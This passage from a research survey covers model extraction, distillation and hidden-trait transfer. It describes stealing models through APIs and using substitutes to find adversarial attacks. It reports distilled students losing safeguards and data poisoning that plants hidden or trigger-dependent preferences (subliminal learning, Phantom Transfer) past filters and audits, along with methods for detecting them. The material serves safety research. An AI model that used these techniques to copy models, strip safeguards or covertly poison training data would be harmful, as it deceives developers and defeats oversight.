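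### Accuracy and fidelity

A student model can perform the teacher's task well without closely resembling the teacher. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) therefore distinguishes accuracy, which is how often the student is right, from fidelity, which is how often the student agrees with the teacher, including when the teacher is wrong.

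Suppose a teacher answers 100 arithmetic questions and gets 90 right. Student A gives the teacher's answer every time, so its accuracy is 90% and its fidelity is 100%. Student B gets all 100 right, so its accuracy is 100% but its fidelity is only 90%. Student C gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes fall on questions the teacher answered correctly, so its fidelity is only 80%. A and C have the same accuracy, even though A is a perfect copy of the teacher and C is the least like it of the three.

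Fidelity is how closely a student model's answers match its teacher's, including the wrong ones. An adversary needs it to build a substitute model or to predict a student's tendencies from the teacher's, while a company that wants a better product needs accuracy.

A copy's fidelity, meaning how often it gives the same answer as the original, depends on the inputs, as a tendency does. Jagielski and colleagues copied a small model that classifies pictures of clothing, and gave the copier advantages that included the original's training images and settings. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of images altered to fool the original and 60.2% of images made of random noise. Reusing the original's random seeds raised agreement on ordinary images only to 93.7%. Training on another model's answers produces agreement mostly on inputs like those in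 the training set.

Language models complicate the measurement because they sample their answers at random. If a teacher refuses a request 30% of the time, two of its answers will match, as refusals or non-refusals, only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²). Even a perfect copy would agree with the teacher only 58% of the time. Researchers therefore have to compare how often each model gives each kind of answer, or compare the student's agreement with the teacher to the teacher's agreement with itself.

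### Copying models through prediction APIs

Perfect copies are possible when the model is simple enough. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied services on which customers could train small models and offer predictions from them. One common type, logistic regression, takes *d* numbers as input and returns a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

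The adversary knows the input *x* and sees the output probability *p*, but doesn't know the *d* weights in *w* or the constant β. Since log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β, each query gives one linear equation in these *d* + 1 unknowns, and *d* + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all of them.

Tramèr and colleagues copied models they had trained in their own accounts. They copied one model on Amazon's service with 650 queries and another with 1,485. With a different method, they copied two decision trees on another service, BigML, with 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When the researchers used only the predicted label and ignored the probabilities, they still reached more than 99% agreement for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

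Equation-solving has recovered only a small part of a large language model, which has billions of weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) targeted the last layer, which turns an internal list of *h* numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. There may be 100,000 scores, but they can vary in only *h* independent ways because they all come from the same *h* numbers. If an adversary collects the full set of scores for each of more than *h* prompts, the extra sets are weighted sums of the others. The adversary can use this to work out *h* and, with further algebra, the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates.

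The API returned only a few token probabilities, but it also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, and Carlini and colleagues could use the two together to reconstruct the full scores. They recovered the whole layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the value of *h* for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

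Providers have since restricted their APIs further, and the leading closed models now return few token probabilities or none. The stolen layer would be of little use for mapping tendencies anyway, because an adversary can learn the model's width from it but almost nothing about how often the model refuses or flatters. An adversary who wants to copy a closed model's behaviour has to train a student model on its text.

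### Substitutes and shared weaknesses

A copy can be useful to an attacker even if it's far from perfect. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) built a substitute for an image classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, seeing only the label it gave each image. They then used the substitute to find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. When they sent these to MetaMind's classifier, it misclassified 84.24% of them.

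The researchers repeated the test on models hosted by Amazon and Google, using simple logistic regressions as substitutes, and got error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) gives the same two figures and reports that the attacks took only 800 queries. The weaknesses carried over even between quite different kinds of models.

Rather than make the substitute as accurate as possible, Papernot and colleagues chose queries to show where the target switches from one label to another, because small changes to an input are most likely to change its label near those boundaries. When the researchers used random noise as queries instead, the substitutes failed to learn. An attacker therefore needs a substitute that matches the target near the boundaries, and may succeed even if the two often disagree elsewhere.

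*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Angell and colleagues on jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The study found that jailbreaks carry over more readily between models with similar internal representations, and that distillation on harmless data makes those representations more similar. A student trained only on ordinary answers may therefore come to share some of its teacher's weaknesses.

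### Imitating translation systems and chatbots

The first convincing copies of commercial language systems imitated machine translation services. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) sent about 4.5 million English sentences to services from Google, Bing and Systran, and trained their own models on the German translations. They estimated that the data for one model could cost as little as $10. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference translation. All three imitations came within 0.6 points of the originals, with Bing's system scoring 32.9 and its imitation 32.4.

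Those scores measure accuracy. To measure fidelity, Wallace and colleagues separately copied systems they had trained themselves, and used BLEU to compare each copy's output with the original's. Copies scored up to 70.5 against their originals, while two systems trained on the same data from different random starting points scored 62.1 against each other. Even a copy with a different architecture, trained on a different kind of text, scored 63.2.

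The imitations also helped the researchers find errors in the commercial systems. For example, changing 100°F to 102°F in a cry for help made Google's translator give the temperature as 22°C, which is mild.

A modest set of sentences can cover most of what a translation model does, but chatbots do many different jobs. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that student models picked up ChatGPT's style much faster than its abilities. The team trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, mainly on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

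The students did much worse on tests of fact. On a set of factual questions, a 13-billion-parameter base model scored 20 before training on the conversations and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. Copying one narrow skill worked far better than copying everything at once. The same base model scored 27 when the researchers trained it on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of the same type.

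Style transferred almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained student did so 81% of the time. ChatGPT itself used a list only 83% of the time when asked the same question again, so on this measure the student matched ChatGPT's first answers almost as well as ChatGPT's own second answers did. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% in the base model to 98% in the student, although many of the student's facts were wrong.

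The finding about ability is now more dated than the finding about style. Gudibande and colleagues blamed the weak base models of the time and expected imitation to work better with stronger ones. Base models have improved greatly since then, and developers can now train on reasoning traces as well as final answers. Mansurov and colleagues note that DeepSeek trained smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning data from R1, and that the developers of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 also improved their smaller models through distillation.

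### Whether safeguards carry over

The student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained on ChatGPT's answers inherited its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The more ChatGPT data they were trained on, the less toxic their responses to provocative text became, because they learned to decline as ChatGPT did. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, however, warn that distilled models lack their teachers' safeguards, which seems to contradict the idea that tendencies carry over.

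Those students presumably learned to decline because the posted conversations included refusals. Someone who wants a better product would remove the refusals, since a model learns nothing about coding or medicine from them. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested training without them. They sent 48,000 medical questions to Meditron-7B, an open medical model, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 25,000 harmless answers, all for about $12. Copying a translator in 2020 cost about the same, but this copy behaved differently from its teacher outside its training material. On 50 harmful prompts, the student gave unsafe answers to 86%, compared with 66% for Meditron and 46% for Llama 3 before the training.

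This differs somewhat from the loss that providers describe, because a teacher that answers two-thirds of harmful prompts unsafely has few safeguards to pass on. The student may have inherited some of Meditron's unsafe behavior, but it ended up less safe than both Meditron and Llama 3, so the training probably also weakened the caution that Llama 3 already had. The test was also small, and the student gave only ten more unsafe answers than the teacher.

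Refusals can also be missing because nothing in the adversary's queries provokes them. Mansurov and colleagues tested this by training teachers to refuse any request that contained a particular trigger and to behave normally otherwise. They then trained students on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions, without any examples of the refusals. The teachers refused at least 99% of the prompts with the trigger. The students trained on the teachers' text refused about 1%, hardly more than before training.

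Students that instead learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token refused 57.5% of the triggered prompts on average, and one refused 85.5%. Text records only the token the teacher wrote at each step, while the probabilities also show what it might have written. In the experiments of Tramèr and colleagues, copying a model without using its probabilities took more queries, but here training without them nearly stopped the trait from passing to the students.

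The figures for probabilities may be unusually high because they come from the most successful of four triggers, which the researchers made from common words such as "name" and "many" that also appear in the training data. But for most closed models, the result for text is what matters. If an adversary asks only about coding and receives only text, the student has little chance to learn which requests the teacher refuses.

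Training can also make a student less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if it already had that habit. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used 15,000 harmless instructions to distill larger models into three small ones that their developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where each small model's result changed most. "Chat format" means the training examples included the special markers that chatbots use to separate the user's words from the model's, and "plain format" means they didn't.

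| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

For the last column, the researchers fine-tuned the students on the dataset's own human-written answers. For Gemma and Qwen, this did about as much damage as distillation, so the teacher can't be the main cause. Fine-tuning on harmless material seems to weaken refusals no matter who wrote it. The format also matters a great deal, at least for Gemma and Qwen, whose refusals weakened little when the researchers left out the chat markers. On other tests the changes were often much smaller.

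Including the teacher's refusals in the training data can make the student less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They trained three open models on these responses and tested the students on different harmful prompts. The teacher gave unsafe answers to only 3.1%. Gemma 2 2B's rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% before training to 21.6% afterwards, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama 3 8B's rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount.

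Part of the explanation may be that o1-mini often didn't refuse outright. A judge model classed about a third of its responses as "boundary" cases, such as a careful discussion of a sensitive subject that stops short of anything dangerous. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suggest that the students learned to engage with such subjects without learning where to stop. When the researchers removed the boundary cases, the harm shrank, and two of the students ended up safer than before training. The students also got worse at school mathematics, which suggests the training overwrote other things they had learned.

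Developers can deliberately pass on a teacher's safety behaviour without making the student overcautious, as in *SafeSteer* (2026), where the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that different teachers produced students with different levels of safety, and that larger or more capable teachers were not always better.

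These results resolve most of the contradiction. A student tends to copy the teacher's behavior on the prompts in the training set. On other prompts, it relies on its own earlier training, which the new training may have weakened. The providers' warning therefore holds for a student trained only on coding answers. Some providers also run separate filters alongside a model. A student can't inherit these filters, and it can learn their effects only from any refusals they leave in the answers.

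This limits what a tendency map can predict. If an adversary measures how the target answers coding questions and then trains a student model on such answers, the map should describe the student's coding behavior fairly well. The target's refusal rate on questions about weapons would be little help in predicting how that student behaves.

### Government tests of Chinese models

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) summarises tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. They are unlikely to have learned that second tendency from an American teacher,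 so DeepSeek's own data or later training probably influenced it more.

A newer Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that it refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten longer tasks that required developing working exploits for known software flaws. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. Z.ai was not among the three laboratories that Anthropic accused in February 2026.

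Moonshot was among them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations. The testers had switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so the assessment doesn't compare how often the models refuse.

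The GLM-5.2 assessment compares refusals, but on unequal terms. CAISI tested the American models with all the safeguards a customer would meet, including separate filters, but ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers from downloaded weights. It tested DeepSeek's models the same way in 2025, as TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* points out. This method fairly shows what someone who downloads the weights can do, but it exaggerates the difference between the models themselves.

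None of these tests can show that distillation caused the weak safeguards, because a developer that put less effort into safety training would get similar results without distilling another model.

### Models that say they are Claude

Some models name the wrong developer, as the fingerprinting tests with LLMmap showed. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models did so. Five claimed to come from OpenAI, four from DeepSeek and four from Anthropic, with some making more than one claim. No developer wants its product to be identified as a rival's, so this inheritance was probably unintended.

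Nathan Lambert, who writes about how developers train language models, explains in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models* (2026) why some Chinese models give their name as Claude. Their developers fine-tune them on Claude's reasoning text, which they get by working around the API's intended behaviour, and the models pick up groups of tokens that recur in the text. Lambert thinks final answers alone probably wouldn't teach a model to call itself Claude. If he is right, the wrong name is a sign that the developer obtained reasoning text that Anthropic tries to hide.

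But a model can give the wrong name for other reasons. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) cites Google's Gemini Pro, which claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin. Google seems unlikely to have distilled Baidu's model. The public internet contains a lot of chatbot output, and *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) notes that models probably absorb some of it in pre-training. Developers may also have trained on another model's answers with permission. In *Just Ask*, the models that claimed to be DeepSeek's came from companies such as Arcee and Prime Intellect, which could have used the public datasets of DeepSeek's traces.

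A model can also name its maker correctly after heavy distillation. Microsoft built Phi-4 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, yet *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* found that Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft, sometimes together with OpenAI. Careful selection of the training data can evidently remove most signs of distillation. A correct name therefore reveals almost nothing about where a model's training text came from, though a wrong name is some evidence.

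A name is also one of the easiest traits to inherit, because it is only a few words long and the right answer hardly changes between conversations. A student needs many more examples to learn how readily to refuse questions about drug doses, because that depends on the details of each request. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* also concludes that Alibaba's Qwen-Max-0919 absorbed much of Claude's safety behaviour. This would contradict the providers' warnings, but the evidence is a set of suspicious replies to prompts designed to draw out the model's identity. Models from different companies can refuse in similar ways without one having copied the other.

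A wrong name may also survive later training more easily than other traits. Lambert describes fine-tuning on another model's text as only the start of a long process that includes extensive reinforcement learning. If that reinforcement learning rewards working code and correct proofs, it would do little to change what the model calls itself. A habit that lowered the model's scores, such as refusing legitimate security questions, would be more likely to disappear.

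Researchers could test whether a deeper trait had passed to the student by training the same base model twice, once on the teacher's answers and once on another model's answers to the same prompts, then checking which student behaves more like the teacher on prompts outside the training set. Wallace and colleagues used a similar baseline in 2020, comparing their copies with two systems trained separately on the same data. When a model calls itself Claude, there is no such comparison to show whether it also inherited deeper traits.

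## Traits that pass through data that does not mention them

A student model can learn to call itself Claude because its training text contains words that lead it to do so. In July 2025, researchers reported that a student can also pick up a trait from text in which no reader would find it, an effect they called subliminal learning. If this happens outside the laboratory, a developer can't read the teacher model's answers to find out what a student will inherit, and someone who wants to pass on a tendency can hide it in those answers.

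### From a love of cats to a list of numbers

The best-known experiment comes from Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version of the work that appeared in Nature. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated it with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, in four steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
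2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
3. A program discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, until 10,000 valid answers remain.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, on those answers. The student never sees the system prompt about cats.

The student then answers 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. It names cats more often than it did before training, and sometimes adds a remark like "Purrfect!"

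Cloud and colleagues found the same effect with other traits, including a general tendency towards harmful or hostile answers. It also worked when they fine-tuned the teacher to have the trait instead of prompting it, and when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces instead of numbers. Nief and colleagues report that the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but that Qwen students picked up a preference for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

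Students did not reliably pick up the preference when the teacher was a different model. One exception, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, was that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint (saved set of weights). The number lists therefore seemed to contain patterns that affect only closely related models. This would protect a closed model like Claude to some extent, because an outside company can't start its student from Claude's weights.

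### How numbers could carry a preference

The original explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. For example, a model might have only two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. Its liking for cats equals *a*, and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*. Fine-tuning the teacher to like cats raises *a* to 0.2, which also shifts the teacher's numbers by 0.2. The student starts with both weights at zero and trains to match those numbers. Both weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each by 0.1. The student now writes the same numbers as the teacher, and its liking for cats has gone up by 0.1, half as much as the teacher's.

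Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, give the general version. Let Δ be the direction in which fine-tuning moved the teacher's weights, ε the distance it moved them, and δ the change in the student's weights. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

‖δ‖² − 2ε (δ · Δ)

The product δ · Δ is positive if the student moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, and a small enough step like this brings the student closer to the teacher. In the example, the change is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02. In a different model, the numbers might depend on *b* and some third weight, so learning to match them would not change *a*.

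Another explanation is token entanglement. The attack by Carlini and colleagues showed that a language model's token scores can't all vary independently, so raising one shifts some others. Nief and colleagues describe a hypothesis by Zur and colleagues that "owl" and "087" could be linked in this way. A teacher model that favors owls would produce "087" slightly more often, and a student model that learned to do the same would become slightly more likely to produce "owl".

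If entangled tokens fully explained the transfer, the order of the numbers wouldn't matter. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* by recording how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. They then took ordinary number lists from a model without the preference and replaced every number with a random draw from those frequencies. Students based on Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million weights, still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference as they did from the teacher's real lists. For OLMo-1B, a larger open model, the range was only 5% to 36%. Earlier studies of larger chat models found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect. The share of the signal that lies in the frequencies evidently depends on the model.

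Schrodi and colleagues looked for the part of the data that transmits the trait. Most of the numbers written by a teacher that prefers cats are the same ones it would write without that preference. The exceptions are divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that the effect disappeared when Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training. This result doesn't explain why learning a few unusual numbers should make a student name cats, so it is compatible with both of the other explanations.

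### The dispute over LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artefact of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. LoRA leaves each original matrix of weights, W₀, as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds to the original:

W = W₀ + (α / r) BA

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is the rank. α controls the size of the change. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. A higher rank allows training to make a wider range of changes to the matrix.

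As Nief and colleagues increased the rank, transfer grew stronger up to a peak and then weakened. A preference for cats passed to the student most strongly at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. A preference for dolphins didn't pass at any rank, and full fine-tuning transferred nothing.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. Qwen's default system prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba. Nief and colleagues used this prompt while training a student at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 50.4% of its answers named wolves. With an empty system prompt, only 12.9% did, not far above the 8.9% before training. In similar tests with cats and eagles, they recovered most of the effect by applying the LoRA changes only where the model was processing the word "Qwen". So the preference was apparently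 tied to words that appeared in both training and testing. A developer who trained a student with one system prompt and sold it with another might lose the trait without knowing it was there.

Feng (2026) responded in a LessWrong post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, with experiments on the same Qwen model. Nief and colleagues had used a single learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, but in their version of LoRA low ranks need larger steps than high ones. Once Feng tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the low ranks transferred the preference too. The highest rank tested and full fine-tuning still transferred nothing from 10,000 examples. With 250,000 examples, every rank transferred the preference, and full fine-tuning nearly matched them as the data approached a million examples.

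The examples had to be different. Training on the same 10,000 up to 40 times had less effect than training on 25,800 different ones twice. Feng suggests that each new divergence token rules out more of the preferences the teacher might have had, until only the right one fits all the tokens.

Feng also found that a test can miss a trait that is already developing. In one full fine-tuning run, the student almost never said "cat" during the first thousand steps, although the probability it gave to the word was rising steadily. The sampling settings excluded unlikely words, so "cat" didn't appear until its probability was high enough. Someone probing that student through an API that returned only text would have concluded that it had no preference for "cat".

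Tang and colleagues got traits to transfer through full fine-tuning with only 10,000 examples by changing the optimiser, the rule that turns each error into a change in the weights. They saw no transfer with AdamW, a standard choice for language models, at any of eight learning rates. With plain stochastic gradient descent, students picked up a preference for dogs and a weaker one for lions. Plain gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error, as in the two-weight example, while AdamW rescales those changes. This difference may explain why the optimiser matters, but Tang and colleagues did not establish the cause. The successful students became noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

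The experiments therefore agree more than the papers' titles suggest. Subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA, but in all three studies, full fine-tuning with the usual kind of optimiser transferred no traits from 10,000 number lists. A fully fine-tuned model would probably inherit traits only from far more data of this kind.

The studies are harder to compare on whether the effect depends on matching prompts, because Tang and colleagues used base models, which continue text and have no system prompt or chat format. They trained students on plain lists of numbers and tested them with unfinished sentences about a favourite animal, and the students still acquired the preference. But when Nief and colleagues removed the chat markers from both training and testing for Qwen, the effect disappeared. Matching prompts may therefore matter only for chat models, or only for some of them.

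Hatami and colleagues don't settle the dispute, because they trained all their students with LoRA at rank 8 and started each one from its teacher's base model. But they showed that the effect extends to models that process images. They trained teachers to prefer pictures of a certain animal, then had them count coloured shapes in unrelated images and write numbers from a range that depended on the count. In the strongest case, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred pandas chose the panda out of six pictures 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a student trained on a neutral teacher's numbers. Preferences for faces with certain features, such as beards or hats, transferred by 3.5 percentage points at most, and most of those results could have been due to chance.

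The student whose teacher preferred pandas also explained its choices in words closer to the teacher's, even after the researchers removed the animals' names. When one tendency passes to a student, others can therefore pass with it.

### Transfer between unrelated models

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the teacher and student need to share their starting weights. They trained many students on each kind of pairing and compared them with control students, whose teacher did not have the preference. The table shows how many students gave the animal's name a higher probability than any control did, and the median increase among those students.

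| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights therefore help but are not essential, which the original explanation can't fully account for. A few students of unrelated teachers changed a great deal. The largest increase was 61 points, for two Pythia models with different starting weights and data order. But the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after long training that damaged the student's general ability, and an adversary would not want to damage its product that way to give it a hidden preference.

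If teachers with stronger preferences pass more of them on, a tendency map might help an adversary predict what will transfer. Tang and colleagues examined 102 teachers they had trained to like dogs. When teacher and student came from the same model, the strength of the teacher's preference explained about 74% of the variation in how the students ranked. It explained only 12% to 44% for students based on six closely related models. The map would presumably predict transfer even less well for students based on an unrelated model.

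Transfer between different models was more consistent when the student wrote a text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for the next token at each position. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In a related experiment with two copies of the same model, the teacher's five to thirty most likely tokens were enough for transfer.

Some APIs return that many token probabilities, but usually only for text the model has just written, and an adversary would need them for every position in the student's text. This kind of transfer is also less hidden than the kind that works through numbers, because the teacher's probabilities could favour the word "bear" even though the texts did not mention animals. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the calculation, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to a larger Pythia model.

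### Phantom Transfer

Number lists would look odd in a commercial assistant's training data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instead hid a preference in ordinary answers, and the preference passed between models from different companies.

The teacher models were Google's Gemma-3-12B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which answered prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. A system prompt told the teacher to write with positive feeling towards one target, either Ronald Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The researchers also asked for short answers, so that the dataset would appear to teach only brevity. They then discarded any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target, or in which a judge model detected any hint of the sentiment in three readings. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as the description of an API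 as "A software intermediary" in the dataset favouring the United Kingdom.

The students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B. After training, the researchers asked each one, in 50 different ways, to name its favourite leader, religion or country. GPT-4.1 students trained on Gemma's answers, with a random tenth of the data removed, named Reagan 80% of the time, Catholicism 64%, the United Kingdom 50% and Stalin 33%.

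Draganov and colleagues then trained three more students on sets of 20,000 answers from Gemma-3. The table shows how often each student named the target.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Control students, trained on answers that the teacher wrote without the sentiment prompt, never named either target, so the preference must have come from the way the teacher wrote. Its strength followed no obvious pattern. Gemma-4, from the same family as the teacher, was the least affected by the Reagan data. Qwen3 was the most affected by that data but the least affected by the Catholicism data. Results were similarly uneven when Draganov and colleagues tried 30 public figures as targets, although larger students tended to be more susceptible.

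Unless Draganov and colleagues state otherwise, these figures also come from datasets in which a teacher with the sentiment prompt wrote every answer, a condition an attacker could rarely count on. When they mixed in clean answers, the strength of the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, since both were 40% poisoned. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that the effect of poisoning depends on the absolute number of bad examples. Mixing a suspect dataset into a much larger clean one should still give a developer some protection against Phantom Transfer.

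The type of prompt also mattered. Gemma-3 students trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts named Catholicism more than half the time. With 5,000 moderately open-ended prompts, the figure stayed below 20%. A request for a story gives the teacher more room to express a sentiment than an arithmetic question does. Draganov and colleagues suggest that different models connect the same shades of wording with the same target because they learn similar associations in pre-training. One answer that a later filter caught in the pro-British data listed "bin liners", the British term for trash bags, among the things people forget to buy for a party, and thousands of fainter hints might have a combined effect.

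If this is right, Phantom Transfer has more in common with the open copying of style than with the number experiments, and the student's starting weights would matter less. But another experiment in the paper doesn't fit this explanation well. Draganov and colleagues produced the sentiment by altering the teacher's internal activity instead of prompting it, and left the answers unfiltered. Many of these answers praised the target openly, yet they mostly affected students less than the carefully filtered ones did. The researchers say they find this confusing.

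None of the 11 ways of filtering or rewriting the dataset that they tested reliably removed the sentiment.

Audits of the finished students gave mixed results. The automated auditor Petri gave Reagan-favouring students about the same scores as clean ones. Direct questions, such as asking for the model's favourite thing, worked much better. A judge model flagged something unusual in all the tests of affected students, compared with 30% of the tests of clean ones. Direct questions were much less effective when the preference depended on a trigger. To create this kind of preference, the researchers had the teacher rewrite the prompts with a liking for Reagan and answer them with a liking for Catholicism. These examples made up half of the training data. The resulting students favoured Catholicism mainly when a question mentioned Reagan. A prober would have to guess the trigger to add this tendency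 to a map.

### Recovering the hidden trait

A dataset as a whole may reveal a hidden sentiment even if no single answer does. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. From each embedding they subtracted that of a clean model's answer to the same prompt. They then averaged the differences over the dataset and found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary that were closest to that average.

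When a clean version of the teacher was available for comparison, at least one of the 20 terms was related to the true target in 97% of cases, while a wrong target matched in 7%. When only other models were available, the figures were 57% and 11%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 with the right teacher and 0.46 without it.

Knowing which model was the teacher helps because models express the same sentiment in different words. For sentiment about the United Kingdom, GPT-4.1's answers tended to include words like "telly" and "bloke", and Gemma's words like "antiques" and "vintage". The method often finds the general subject, such as religion, but not the exact target. It also can't distinguish praise from criticism. Jürß and Liò tested it only on fully poisoned datasets.

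Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, went further and reconstructed the teacher's instructions from its numbers. Instead of fine-tuning the model's weights, Hu and colleagues searched for a system prompt *s* that would make the training answers as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

−log p(answer | question, s)

The SALVE paper proves that, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no other prompt fits the data better than the teacher's own. Trying every possible prompt is impossible, so SALVE starts with 128 lists of numbers in place of the prompt's words and adjusts them to fit the data. It then asks the model to put this artificial prompt into words and builds up the text sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that fit best.

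SALVE reconstructed 20 prompts from number lists written by Qwen teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and 18 of the prompts named the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". An earlier method that also asks the model to describe an artificial prompt named the animal in 17 of 20 runs, while seven other search methods never did. SALVE also recovered traits from preference data that researchers had selected to carry them.

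SALVE identified the preferred animal from the training data of two Llama 3 students, even though the usual LoRA training had given them almost no preference for it. The Llama students did pick up the preference when Hu and colleagues changed the training, either by adding 16 random tokens to the system prompt or by adjusting only the part of the model that represents individual tokens. A developer whose first student shows no sign of a hidden trait therefore can't assume that the same dataset is safe for training another.

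SALVE would probably work less well for an adversary trying to extract a closed model's hidden instructions or tendencies from its answers. In the number experiments, Hu and colleagues ran the search on the same model that had written the data, which required access to its weights. An outsider would have to use a substitute model.

### How dependable the effect is

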